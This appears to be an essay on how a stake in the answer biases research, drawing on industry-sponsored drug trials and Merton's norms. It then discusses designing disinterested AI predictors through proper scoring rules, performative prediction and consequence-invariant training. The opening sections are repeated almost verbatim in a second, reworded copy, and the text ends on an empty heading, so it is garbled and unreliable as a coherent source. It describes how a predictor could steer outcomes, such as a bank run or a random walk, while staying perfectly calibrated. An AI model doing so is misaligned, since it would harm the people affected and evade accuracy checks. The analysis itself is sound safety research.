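# Safeguards against researcher self-interest and the design of disinterested predictive AI

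## How a stake in the answer distorts findings and predictions

Scientists often stand to gain more from one result than from another, as when a company pays for the trial of its own drug or a psychologist tests the theory she is known for. Research institutions have developed safeguards against the distortion this can cause, chiefly conflict-of-interest rules, blinding, preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before seeing its data) and replication by opponents. A related problem has appeared in artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers want to build advanced systems that only make predictions and pursue no aims of their own, because they expect such systems to be safer than ones that act. The plan depends on the system gaining nothing from making one prediction rather than another, and it is not yet known which of the scientific safeguards could help ensure this.

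A *stake* is anything other than truth that makes one answer better for the answerer than another. An answerer is *disinterested* if it has no stake in what its answers bring about. The word does not mean uninterested, and a disinterested answerer can still be wrong. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* to describe the predictor at the centre of their planned system, Scientist AI.

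### Routes from a stake to a finding

Bias in research means a systematic deviation from the truth, as Lisa Bero, who studies the research process, explained at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). It can occur without anyone lying, because a researcher who records every measurement faithfully still makes dozens of decisions before publishing a claim, and a stake in the answer can skew any of them.

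A stake in the answer can distort research as early as the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry, of which 40 percent dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of obesity and other conditions, and 10 percent with highly processed food. Each project may have been sound, but together they draw attention away from the sponsors' products.

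The choice of comparator, the treatment the control group receives, matters as much. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the drug doctors already prescribe. The same article cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the company's products, or a different dose of the same drug. More recently, *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy*, a review of 25 trials, found a strong association between a trial's funding source and its comparator (p = 0.006).

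During the analysis, someone has to decide which patients to exclude, which outcome to put first and when to stop counting. Suppose a drug does nothing and an analyst tests it on five independent outcomes, each with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Real outcomes are correlated, so the chance is usually lower, but it stays above 5 percent. An analyst who hopes the drug works has a reason to find whichever outcome looks significant the most convincing.

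Some data also require judgement before anyone can analyse them. In ProMarket, the economist Tamar Oostrom describes choosing to study antidepressants partly because physicians must interpret a patient's mood to decide whether the patient has improved. Oostrom considers selective publication the most common way that funding distorts findings, since a company that pays for a trial can influence which results are published, where, and in what form.

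### Merton's norm of disinterestedness

Merton (1942) gave the classic sociological account of how science copes with all this. *The Normative Structure of Science* names disinterestedness as one of four norms of science, alongside universalism, organized skepticism and communism, by which he meant the common ownership of findings. Merton thought science was set apart by "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives", not by unusually selfless scientists. People had credited scientists with special motives such as a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity or concern for humanity, but he considered the search for such motives misdirected.

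The control works because other experts can test a scientist's results, and competition for priority gives them reason to. A scientist who wants fame therefore usually does best by being right. Merton used this checking to explain what he took to be the near absence of fraud in science, and said there was no satisfactory evidence that scientists had more integrity than other people. He added that the control weakens when experts deal with lay people instead of each other, because lay people often cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one.

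Merton's mechanism works best against false statements, which peers can expose by trying and failing to reproduce the result. It is weaker against the routes described above, because peers cannot check a trial that was never published or a comparison that nobody ran.

### Evidence from industry-sponsored trials

Medicine has the best measurements of the effect, because many groups with different interests test the same kinds of product. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated the review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an international organisation that compiles evidence on health care. They gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies under other sponsorship, and pooled the results as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference.

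Industry-sponsored studies reported that the product worked more often than other studies did (risk ratio 1.27, 95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The gap was larger for overall conclusions (1.34, 1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers), and the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with the studies' own results (0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The estimate for harms, from four papers, was too imprecise to use.

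Lundh and colleagues then checked whether the usual measures of study quality explained the difference. Sponsored and other studies did not differ in how they randomised patients, concealed the allocation, followed patients up, or selected outcomes for reporting. The sponsored studies did better on blinding (1.25, 1.05 to 1.50). These measures therefore do not explain the difference, and a reader using a standard checklist would have rated the sponsored trials slightly higher. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the reviewers' list of possible routes includes the framing of questions and "spin" in the conclusions, which such checklists largely miss.

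Companies pay to test drugs they expect to work, which is an innocent explanation for part of the gap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 89 percent of 409 prominent trials with industry funding favoured the intervention, but a raw count like this does not show how much of the result comes from good drugs and how much from bad practice.

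Later work has tried to compare similar trials. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. It used a ratio of odds ratios, in which a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials showed larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), which shows no clear effect. The ratio was 1.06 in studies of commercial funding in general, but 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies of trials that the funder had likely influenced, an average exaggeration of 12 percent. The team had planned this split in advance but wanted confirmation because the overall result differs from earlier findings.

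*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same drugs under different funders. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Effexor's maker alone had funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same comparators without that sponsorship. Unpublished trials accounted for most of this gap, which shrank once Oostrom added them to the data. Measurable features of trial design, such as dose and length, explained little of it. Oostrom also found that companies pick weaker comparators, which further inflates the simple correlation between funding and results.

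I read these studies together as evidence about control more than about money.

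## How a stake in the answer distorts findings and predictions

Scientists often stand to gain more from one result than from another, as when a company pays for the trial of its own drug or a psychologist tests the theory that made her name. Research institutions have developed safeguards against the distortion this can cause, chiefly conflict-of-interest rules, blinding, preregistration (publishing the plan of a study before seeing its data) and replication by opponents. A related problem has appeared in artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers want to build advanced systems that only make predictions and pursue no aims of their own, because they expect such systems to be safer than ones that act. The plan depends on the system gaining nothing from one prediction over another, and it is unclear which of the scientific safeguards could help to ensure that.

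A *stake* is anything other than truth that makes one answer better for the answerer than another. An answerer is *disinterested* if it has no stake in the effects of its answers. The word does not mean uninterested, and a disinterested answerer can still be wrong. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* to describe the core of their planned system, Scientist AI.

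### Routes from a stake to a finding

A stake in the answer can bias research even when nobody lies, because a researcher who records every measurement faithfully still makes dozens of decisions before publishing a claim, and the stake can influence any of them. Lisa Bero, who studies the research process, defined bias in research as a systematic deviation from the truth at the workshop that led to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

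A stake in the answer can distort research from the choice of question onward. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these, 40 percent dealt with lack of physical activity as a risk factor for obesity and other conditions, and 10 percent dealt with highly processed food. Each project may have been sound, but together they direct attention away from the sponsors' products.

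The comparator, the treatment that the control group receives, also matters because a drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the drug doctors already prescribe. The same article cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, with another product of the same company, or with the same drug at a different dose. More recently, *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy*, a review of 25 trials, found a strong association between who paid for a trial and which comparator it used (p = 0.006).

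During the analysis, someone has to decide which patients to exclude, which outcome to put first and when to stop counting. If a drug does nothing and an analyst tests it on five independent outcomes, each with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The chance is usually lower in practice because real outcomes are correlated, but an analyst who hopes the drug works has a reason to find the one favorable outcome the most convincing.

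Some data need judgement before anyone can analyse them. In a ProMarket article, the economist Tamar Oostrom gives this as one reason for studying antidepressants, since whether a patient has improved depends on how a physician reads the patient's mood. Oostrom considers selective publication the most common way a stake in the answer distorts findings, because a company that pays for a trial can choose which results to publish, where, and in what form.

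### Merton's norm of disinterestedness

The classic account of how science copes with private interests is sociological. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) names disinterestedness as one of four norms of science, alongside universalism, organized skepticism and "communism", the common ownership of findings. Merton thought science was set apart by "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives", not by unusually selfless scientists. Others had credited scientists with a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity or concern for humanity, but he considered this search for special motives misdirected.

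Other experts can test a scientist's results and may sanction spurious claims, so a scientist who wants fame usually does best by being right. Merton used this checking to explain what he took to be the near absence of fraud in science, and saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists had more integrity than other people. He also said that this control weakens when experts deal with lay people instead of each other, because lay people often cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one.

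Peer checking works best against false statements, which peers can expose when they fail to reproduce the results. It is less effective against selection in what researchers study and publish, because peers cannot check an unpublished trial or a comparison that nobody ran.

### Evidence from industry-sponsored trials

Medicine has unusually good measurements of this effect because groups with different interests often test the same products. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, the international organisation that compiles evidence on health care. They gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies under other sponsorship, and pooled the results as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference.

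Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The difference was larger for favourable overall conclusions (1.34, 1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers), and the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with the study's own results (0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The estimate for harms, from four papers, was too imprecise to use. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the updated guideline for trial protocols, still relies on the figure of 1.34.

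Lundh and colleagues then looked for the cause in the usual measures of study quality. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how investigators randomised patients, concealed the allocation, followed patients up or selected outcomes for reporting. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (1.25, 1.05 to 1.50). These measures therefore do not explain the gap, and a reader who trusted a standard checklist might have rated the sponsored trials slightly higher. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the possible explanations the reviewers listed include the framing of questions and "spin" in the conclusions.

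Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because companies pay to test drugs they expect to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 89 percent of 409 prominent trials with industry funding favoured the intervention, but that figure alone can't show how much was due to good drugs and how much to bad practice.

Later work has tried to compare commercially funded trials with otherwise similar ones. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. It used a ratio of odds ratios, in which a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials showed larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), which shows no clear effect. The ratio was 1.06 in studies of commercial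 funding as such, but 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies of the risk that the funder had influenced the trial, an average exaggeration of 12 percent. The researchers had planned this split in advance but called for confirmation because the results differ from earlier findings.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same drugs under different funding. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Effexor's maker alone had funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than in trials against the same comparators without that sponsorship. Selective publication explained most of this difference, which shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. Observable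 features of trial design, such as dose and length, explained little.

These studies suggest that bias comes more from control over the work and its publication than from money itself. The bias also doesn't always favour the sponsor. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers research done before trials in people, and found that studies without industry money reported effects more than twice as large. Only three of the 49 studies were funded by industry alone, so the evidence is weak. The result would make sense, though, if academic laboratories need publishable effects while companies need to know whether a drug works before paying for human trials.

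### Predictors and proper scoring rules

A *predictor* is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions with probabilities. It has no drug to sell, but the way developers score it could still give it a stake in the answer.

The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Take squared error. The predictor reports a probability p, and its loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If the event's real probability is q, the expected loss is

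q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the report does not affect the second, so honest reporting is the best strategy. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train large language models, has the same property.

The argument assumes that making a prediction doesn't change q, but often it does. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, repeats a standard example from the philosophy of science in which an economist forecasts a wheat glut and a fall in price, farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, and the glut never comes. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate over such forecasts back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928, with Merton joining it in 1948. Machine-learning researchers now use the term *performative prediction* for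 a prediction that changes the chance of the event it predicts because people act on it.

A natural goal for a performative question is a *self-consistent answer*, a probability that is still correct after it is announced. If f(p) is the chance of the event once people have heard the prediction p, a self-consistent answer is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one exists and there may be several, but if f jumps, there may be none. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without that care and 20 percent with it. No prediction is self-consistent for these patients, because any prediction above 70 percent lowers the risk to 20 percent and any other prediction leaves it at 90 percent. The prediction with the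 best expected score is exactly 70 percent, which is wrong and leaves the patients without care that would have saved most of them.

### A public forecast of a bank's failure

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run to illustrate how a question can have several self-consistent answers. The version below replaces the paper's numbers with invented ones.

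A predictor publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail. If it publishes nothing, the risk is 0.25. Depositors read the forecast, and the more alarming it is, the more of them withdraw their money. A forecast of 0.30 unsettles a few and raises the risk to 0.30, while a forecast of 0.98 starts a run and raises the risk to 0.98. A forecast of 0.60 would also make itself true, but it is unstable. If the predictor publishes 0.55 instead, the risk comes out below 0.55, and successive corrections lower the forecast to 0.30. If it publishes 0.65, the corrections raise the forecast to 0.98.

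At a self-consistent answer p and q are equal, so the expected squared-error loss reduces to p(1 − p).

| Announcement | Risk of failure afterwards | Stable | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | – | – |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | No | 0.24 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | Yes | 0.0196 |

The forecast that ruins the bank has less than a tenth of the loss of the one that leaves it probably standing. The logarithmic rule has the same problem, with losses of about 0.61 at 0.30 and 0.10 at 0.98. A proper scoring rule rewards the best report on a given state of the world, but it also gives better scores in worlds that are easier to predict. This second property is harmless as long as the predictor cannot affect the world.

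Suppose developers have two *checkpoints*, saved versions of the model from different points in its training. One answers 0.30 to questions of this kind and the other 0.98. When the developers release each on a hundred such banks, about 30 fail with the first checkpoint and about 98 with the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, since banks fail exactly as often as each checkpoint predicted, so testing honesty by calibration reveals no problem. But the second has by far the smaller error, and developers who select for accuracy after release will keep it. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment would create pressure to steer the world.

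Neither version needs a plan, or any representation of banks as things it could cause to fail. Selection alone makes 0.98 the better answer for the predictor, even though each answer would be true once announced, so the predictor has a stake in the sense defined above.

A predictor that actively maximised its score would also distort its answer. The slope of its expected loss at a self-consistent answer is f′(p)(1 − 2p), which is zero only if p is one half or if a slightly different announcement would leave the risk unchanged. At 0.98, announcing a slightly higher number frightens a few more depositors and improves the expected score, so the predictor gains by exaggerating. Near 0.30, it gains by lowering its answer. Oesterheld and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild assumptions about how people respond, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent unless it lies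 at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scoring rules that bring the best answer arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, provided the prediction's influence has a limit. They proved this impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. Even a rule that worked would not determine whether the predictor answers 0.30 or 0.98.

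None of this follows merely from training a model on a fixed archive of past events, because its answers cannot change those events. Hudson lists ways the incentive could still arise. A model might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score, or carry habits from historical data into a setting where its answers do have effects. Competition between models or companies might also favour those whose predictions come true.

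### Where the stake comes from

Scientists have salaries, reputations and favourite theories before a study starts. No institution can remove all of these interests, which is why Merton looked to controls on behaviour. A model has no such interests before training, so any stake it has came from the data, the scoring or the way developers chose among candidates. In principle, developers could avoid creating one. But while a scientist can declare a shareholding, a model may have a stake that nobody created on purpose and nobody knows to ask about.

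The damage also differs. A sponsor's interest can distort the report on a drug without changing how well the drug works, so a later trial can expose the error. In the bank example, the prediction changes what happens, so anyone who checks afterwards will find that the predictor was right.

Each of the four scientific safeguards has a proposed counterpart for predictors. Conflict-of-interest rules disclose or remove a researcher's stake, and the counterpart is to train a predictor so that the effects of its released answers cannot influence its rewards or its selection. Blinding withholds the information researchers would need to favor the result they want, and some researchers would score a predictor only on answers that nobody reads. Preregistration commits researchers to a method before they see the results, and Heitzig wants a rule, fixed in advance, that determines what a predictor reports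 when several answers are self-consistent. Adversarial replication gives the study to people who expect or want a different result, and Hudson would have predictors compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game, so that none gains by making the world easier to predict.

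## Conflict-of-interest rules and training that ignores consequences

The most direct safeguard against a conflict of interest is to remove it before the work starts. A researcher or adviser with an interest in the result can step aside from the decision (recusal) or sell the interest (divestment), and some institutions bar people with such interests from a role. Disclosure rules are weaker because they reveal the interest without removing it.

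Section 208 of the US federal criminal code forbids government employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in an official matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or business partner. An employee who owns shares in a drug company must sell them, stay out of the company's cases or obtain a waiver. The law also covers the outside experts who vote on the advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which recommend whether to approve new drugs.

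Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but only 1 percent of committee members sat out. When the researchers recounted the votes without the conflicted members, the margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but the majority position never changed. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, found that members whose only ties were to the drug's sponsor had about one and a half times the odds of voting for the sponsor as members without ties. For those who sat on the sponsor's advisory boards, the odds were about five times as high as for members without ties. Members with ties to both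 the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear bias.

So removing conflicted voters would probably have changed some votes but few outcomes. But recounting the votes without them doesn't measure the full effect of recusal, because what they said in the discussion before the vote may have influenced other members. The rule also covers only financial interests, so it doesn't address other conflicts, such as a psychologist's attachment to her own theory, which she can't sell as she could sell stock.

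For predictors, the counterpart of conflict-of-interest rules is *consequence-invariant training*, in which no reward, update or choice of model depends on what the model's released answers cause. This training is central to Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero are still developing. Bengio and colleagues give a formal account of it, and *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives a non-technical one. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

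### Recording who said what

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for a purpose, such as to persuade or entertain. Fornasiere and colleagues see two problems with training a model directly on such text: it learns how people pursue goals through language, and it learns to repeat confident claims whether or not they are true.

Bengio and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the data before training, a step they call *contextualization*. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven result. Anything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. In their example, the dataset would not present the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward as a fact, but it would record that the claim appeared on the society's website in 2025. Greetings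 and expressions of taste are neither true nor false, but the record that someone expressed them is true.

Whether a claim is true is a *latent variable*, which the predictor must infer because nobody observed it directly. Whenever a source asserts X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the assertion. The predictor therefore practices judging facts even in fields where almost all the data are claims. Users ask whether X is true, to get an estimate of how the world is rather than what a person would say about it.

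A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the source matters. Suppose a new drug has a 30 percent chance of working. Its manufacturer would announce success 95 percent of the time if it worked and 80 percent of the time if it didn't. After the manufacturer announces success, the chance that the drug works is

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.34.

The announcement barely changes the estimate. If an independent laboratory would report success 90 percent of the time for a working drug and 10 percent of the time for a useless one, its report of success raises the chance that the drug works to about 0.79. A dataset that recorded only "the drug works" would lose the difference between the two reports.

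Experiments on ordinary language models give the idea some support. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text during training. This consistently improved the performance of models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, mainly because the addresses grouped documents by source. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping such information during training on news text has a modest but consistent benefit, beyond the benefit of having a user supply it later.

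These results show that models can use source labels, but they don't show that the labels stop a model from absorbing an unreliable source's claims. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes models that kept acting on false claims in their training documents, even when the documents carried a label such as "from a debunked conspiracy website". After training on documents about the singer Ed Sheeran's sprinting, the models still expected him to beat a runner with a 12-second 100 metres "by a massive margin". Specific corrections reduced the average rate of belief across six claims only to 39.9 percent.

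Scientist AI would have a different training objective, which treats "the website said X" and "X is true" as separate statements and requires a probability for each. That might prevent the leak, but nobody has shown this yet. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve without giving an algorithm for it, and they propose tests that compare a predictor's answers to factual questions with its answers about what people claim. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on an earlier version of the design, Bengio (2025) was asked what might prove hard. He said the meaning of a latent variable could drift away from the words that name it, a related risk that he could not completely rule out.

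### A fixed target for training

The predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a starting distribution, the prior, once the data are taken into account. If P₀ is the prior and D the dataset, the correct answer to the question "how likely is y, given x?" is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

The prior is supposed to be broad and to favour causal explanations with short descriptions. Training minimises an error measure J that is zero when the predictor's answers match the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. The full calculation is far too large for any network to match the posterior exactly, so the actual predictor Q is an approximation that should improve with more computing power.

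Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it has no separate policy for what to report. Its answer depends only on the prior, the data and the question, not on what anyone wants to hear. The answer can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

The posterior also gives the predictor no incentive to look for new data. Fornasiere and colleagues describe two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist would want an experiment to decide between them, but the predictor would just average over both. This is a loss for science, and people or other software would have to make up for it by choosing the experiments. But it also makes the predictor safer in one respect, because a system with the goal of resolving its own uncertainty would have a motive to influence which experiments people ran.

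### The ban on signals from consequences

An honest target is not enough if developers reward the predictor for something else during training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. The player can ensure a correct prediction by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly.

Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause. The ban covers the error measure, the rule for updating the model and the choice of checkpoint. It rules out reinforcement learning on the effects of answers, including the common practice of training models on ratings from people who have read their output. It also rules out selecting predictors by accuracy after release, as in the bank example.

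The ban also covers consequences that developers or their software merely predict. A training program could simulate how depositors would react to each forecast without any contact with real depositors. If it rewarded the forecast with the smallest simulated error, it would favour 0.98 over 0.30, as real releases did. Bengio therefore ruled out both two-way interaction with the world during training and optimising for anticipated errors.

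Developers may still learn from what happens after release, but they may not favour a predictor because its forecast came true. If a bank fails after a public forecast, for example, they can record the failure like any other event, add it to a larger dataset, and train a later predictor on that dataset.

### Released answers as interventions

A predictor that couldn't forecast the effects of its own answers would make bad forecasts whenever people acted on those answers, and it would be useless for judging whether an answer was safe to release. Scientist AI therefore needs a way to predict these effects without being rewarded for them.

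The solution uses a distinction from the theory of causation between observing something and setting it. Suppose a well-informed analyst usually forecasts failure only for banks with bad loans. Anyone who observes the analyst forecasting failure should conclude that the bank probably has bad loans. But if someone overrides the analyst and publishes a forecast chosen in advance, that forecast is no evidence about the loans, although it may still frighten depositors. Statisticians write do(·) for setting a quantity in this way.

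Bengio and colleagues treat each released answer as something set from outside. They write Q̃ for the released answer, to distinguish it from the predictor's own estimate Q, and train the predictor on questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

which asks how likely y is if the system releases the number q. The do(·) part may change estimates only of things that come later. For the bank in the earlier example, the correct answers are 0.25 with no announcement, 0.30 after an announcement of 0.30, and 0.98 after an announcement of 0.98. These are three different questions, and each has one correct answer that follows from the fixed data.

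This setup also requires that when a calculation runs from a released answer to its effects, no training signal from those effects passes back through the answer to change Q. Heitzig points out that the distinction between observing and setting a report matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its own report. If someone simply gives it hypothetical reports, observing and setting produce the same result.

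The predictor needs data on how people react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest writing training questions in the do(·) form and creating small situations in which a prediction affects its outcome, then adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. It is likely to be hardest where accuracy matters most, because a new and widely trusted AI forecaster may have influence that no past forecaster had.

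### Separating the past from the future

The training procedure has to learn about future effects as well as past events, and the two kinds of learning could interfere. Bengio and colleagues offer one construction to keep them apart:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Here Q_past stands for the predictor's beliefs about the data and their causes, and Q_future for its forecasts. The *stop-gradient* operator, sg, passes a value on, but the training algorithm treats that value as a constant when it calculates how to adjust the model. Beliefs about the past can therefore shape forecasts without being changed by forecast errors.

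An invented example with two numbers shows the difference. Let a be the predictor's belief about how strongly depositors react to bad news, and suppose past data indicate that a is 2. Let b be its forecast of withdrawals, which should equal 3a. The combined error is

(a − 2)² + (b − 3a)².

When a and b can both adjust, training reaches a = 2 and b = 6. If something keeps the forecast b at 0, training without the stop-gradient reduces the total error by lowering a to 0.2, so the model loses what it had learned about depositors to fit a bad forecast. With the stop-gradient, a stays at 2 and the whole error remains in the forecast, where developers can find it.

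The construction assumes that every future event depends on a causal mechanism that also governed some past event, so that the predictor can apply what it learned from the data. A practical difficulty is that a neural network usually uses the same weights to produce beliefs about the past and forecasts of the future. Even with a stop-gradient on the beliefs, a forecasting error can change these shared weights, and therefore the beliefs. Bengio and colleagues allow other ways to achieve the separation, and have not yet analysed whether the stop-gradient satisfies their formal definition.

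### The formal definition

A ban on explicit signals might miss an indirect one, so the design also includes a mathematical test of neutrality. If two futures differ in a way that the starting assumptions give no reason to care about, swapping them should not affect training.

A *world* is a complete description of everything true in the past and future. A permitted reshuffling, written σ, is a one-to-one rearrangement of worlds that keeps every past fact and every event's prior probability the same. If someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, one such σ swaps the worlds where it lands heads with matching worlds where it lands tails. The notation σy means the event y after the reshuffling, and σQ means the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the reshuffled question.

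Bengio and colleagues then define consequence-invariance at three levels, each of which must hold for every permitted σ:

- A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every question it can take in both forms.
- An error measure is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ).
- A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is exactly as likely as a step from Q to Q′.

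For the coin, an invariant predictor must give heads and tails the same probability. Scientist AI's design requires only the error measure and the training process to be invariant, because a network that starts from random weights makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly not be invariant at first.

The posterior passes that test. Its answer to the reshuffled question is

P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

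The dataset lies in the past, so σ leaves it unchanged and D can be replaced with σD. The numerator is then the prior probability of the reshuffled event "y and x and D", and the denominator is the prior probability of the reshuffled event "x and D". Reshuffling preserves prior probabilities, so the ratio equals P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D), which is the posterior probability for the original question.

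A similar argument shows that the definition excludes a reward for outcomes. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, and J gives the first a lower error only because releasing it makes one future more likely than another with the same prior probability. Swapping the two futures should then give the second predictor the lower error. But an invariant J gives each predictor the same error before and after the swap, so this J is not invariant.

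A predictor that answers 0.5 to every question passes the invariance test, so invariance alone does not make a predictor accurate. Accuracy has to come from making the posterior the training target, while invariance limits how training may reach that target.

### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues test the definition on a case in which a predictor could steer the outcome without ever being wrong. A marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor announces the chance that the marker will move right. Any chance it announces between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true chance, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated whichever values it picks in that range.

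Suppose the predictor's goal is to get the marker to 5. It can announce 0.75 when the marker is left of 5 and 0.25 when it is right of 5. Each announcement of 0.75 moves the marker half a step to the right on average, so the marker reaches 5 from zero after about ten steps, and checking the forecasts will reveal no error.

The definition excludes this predictor. The relevant σ is a mirror that swaps left and right in all future random events and in the announcements. It preserves the prior if, before release, all announcements are equally likely. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

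Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z),

so its answers at any position z and the mirror position −z must add up to 1, and its answer at zero must be 0.5. The table applies this condition to the steering rule above and to two others, one that pulls the marker toward zero and one that pulls it toward 5 or −5, whichever is nearer.

| Marker's position | Toward 5 | Toward 0 | Toward nearer of 5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
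| −8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Passes the mirror test | No | Yes | Yes |

Steering toward 5 fails because the answers at −3 and 3 add up to 1.5. Steering toward zero passes, an exception Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The marker started at zero, so a predictor that used its forecasts to keep things as they were on the day of its release would pass the mirror test in this example. The last column follows from the same condition, which forbids the predictor from preferring 5 to −5 but still allows it to drive the marker away from the middle.

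In a second version, the positions form a circle and a random draw after release decides where the marker starts. This makes all the positions equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't steer the marker toward any particular one. This symmetry alone would still allow the marker to drift steadily in one direction, because a predictor that gives the same forecast at every position satisfies it. The protection the definition gives therefore depends on how many symmetries the situation has.

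### What the property depends on

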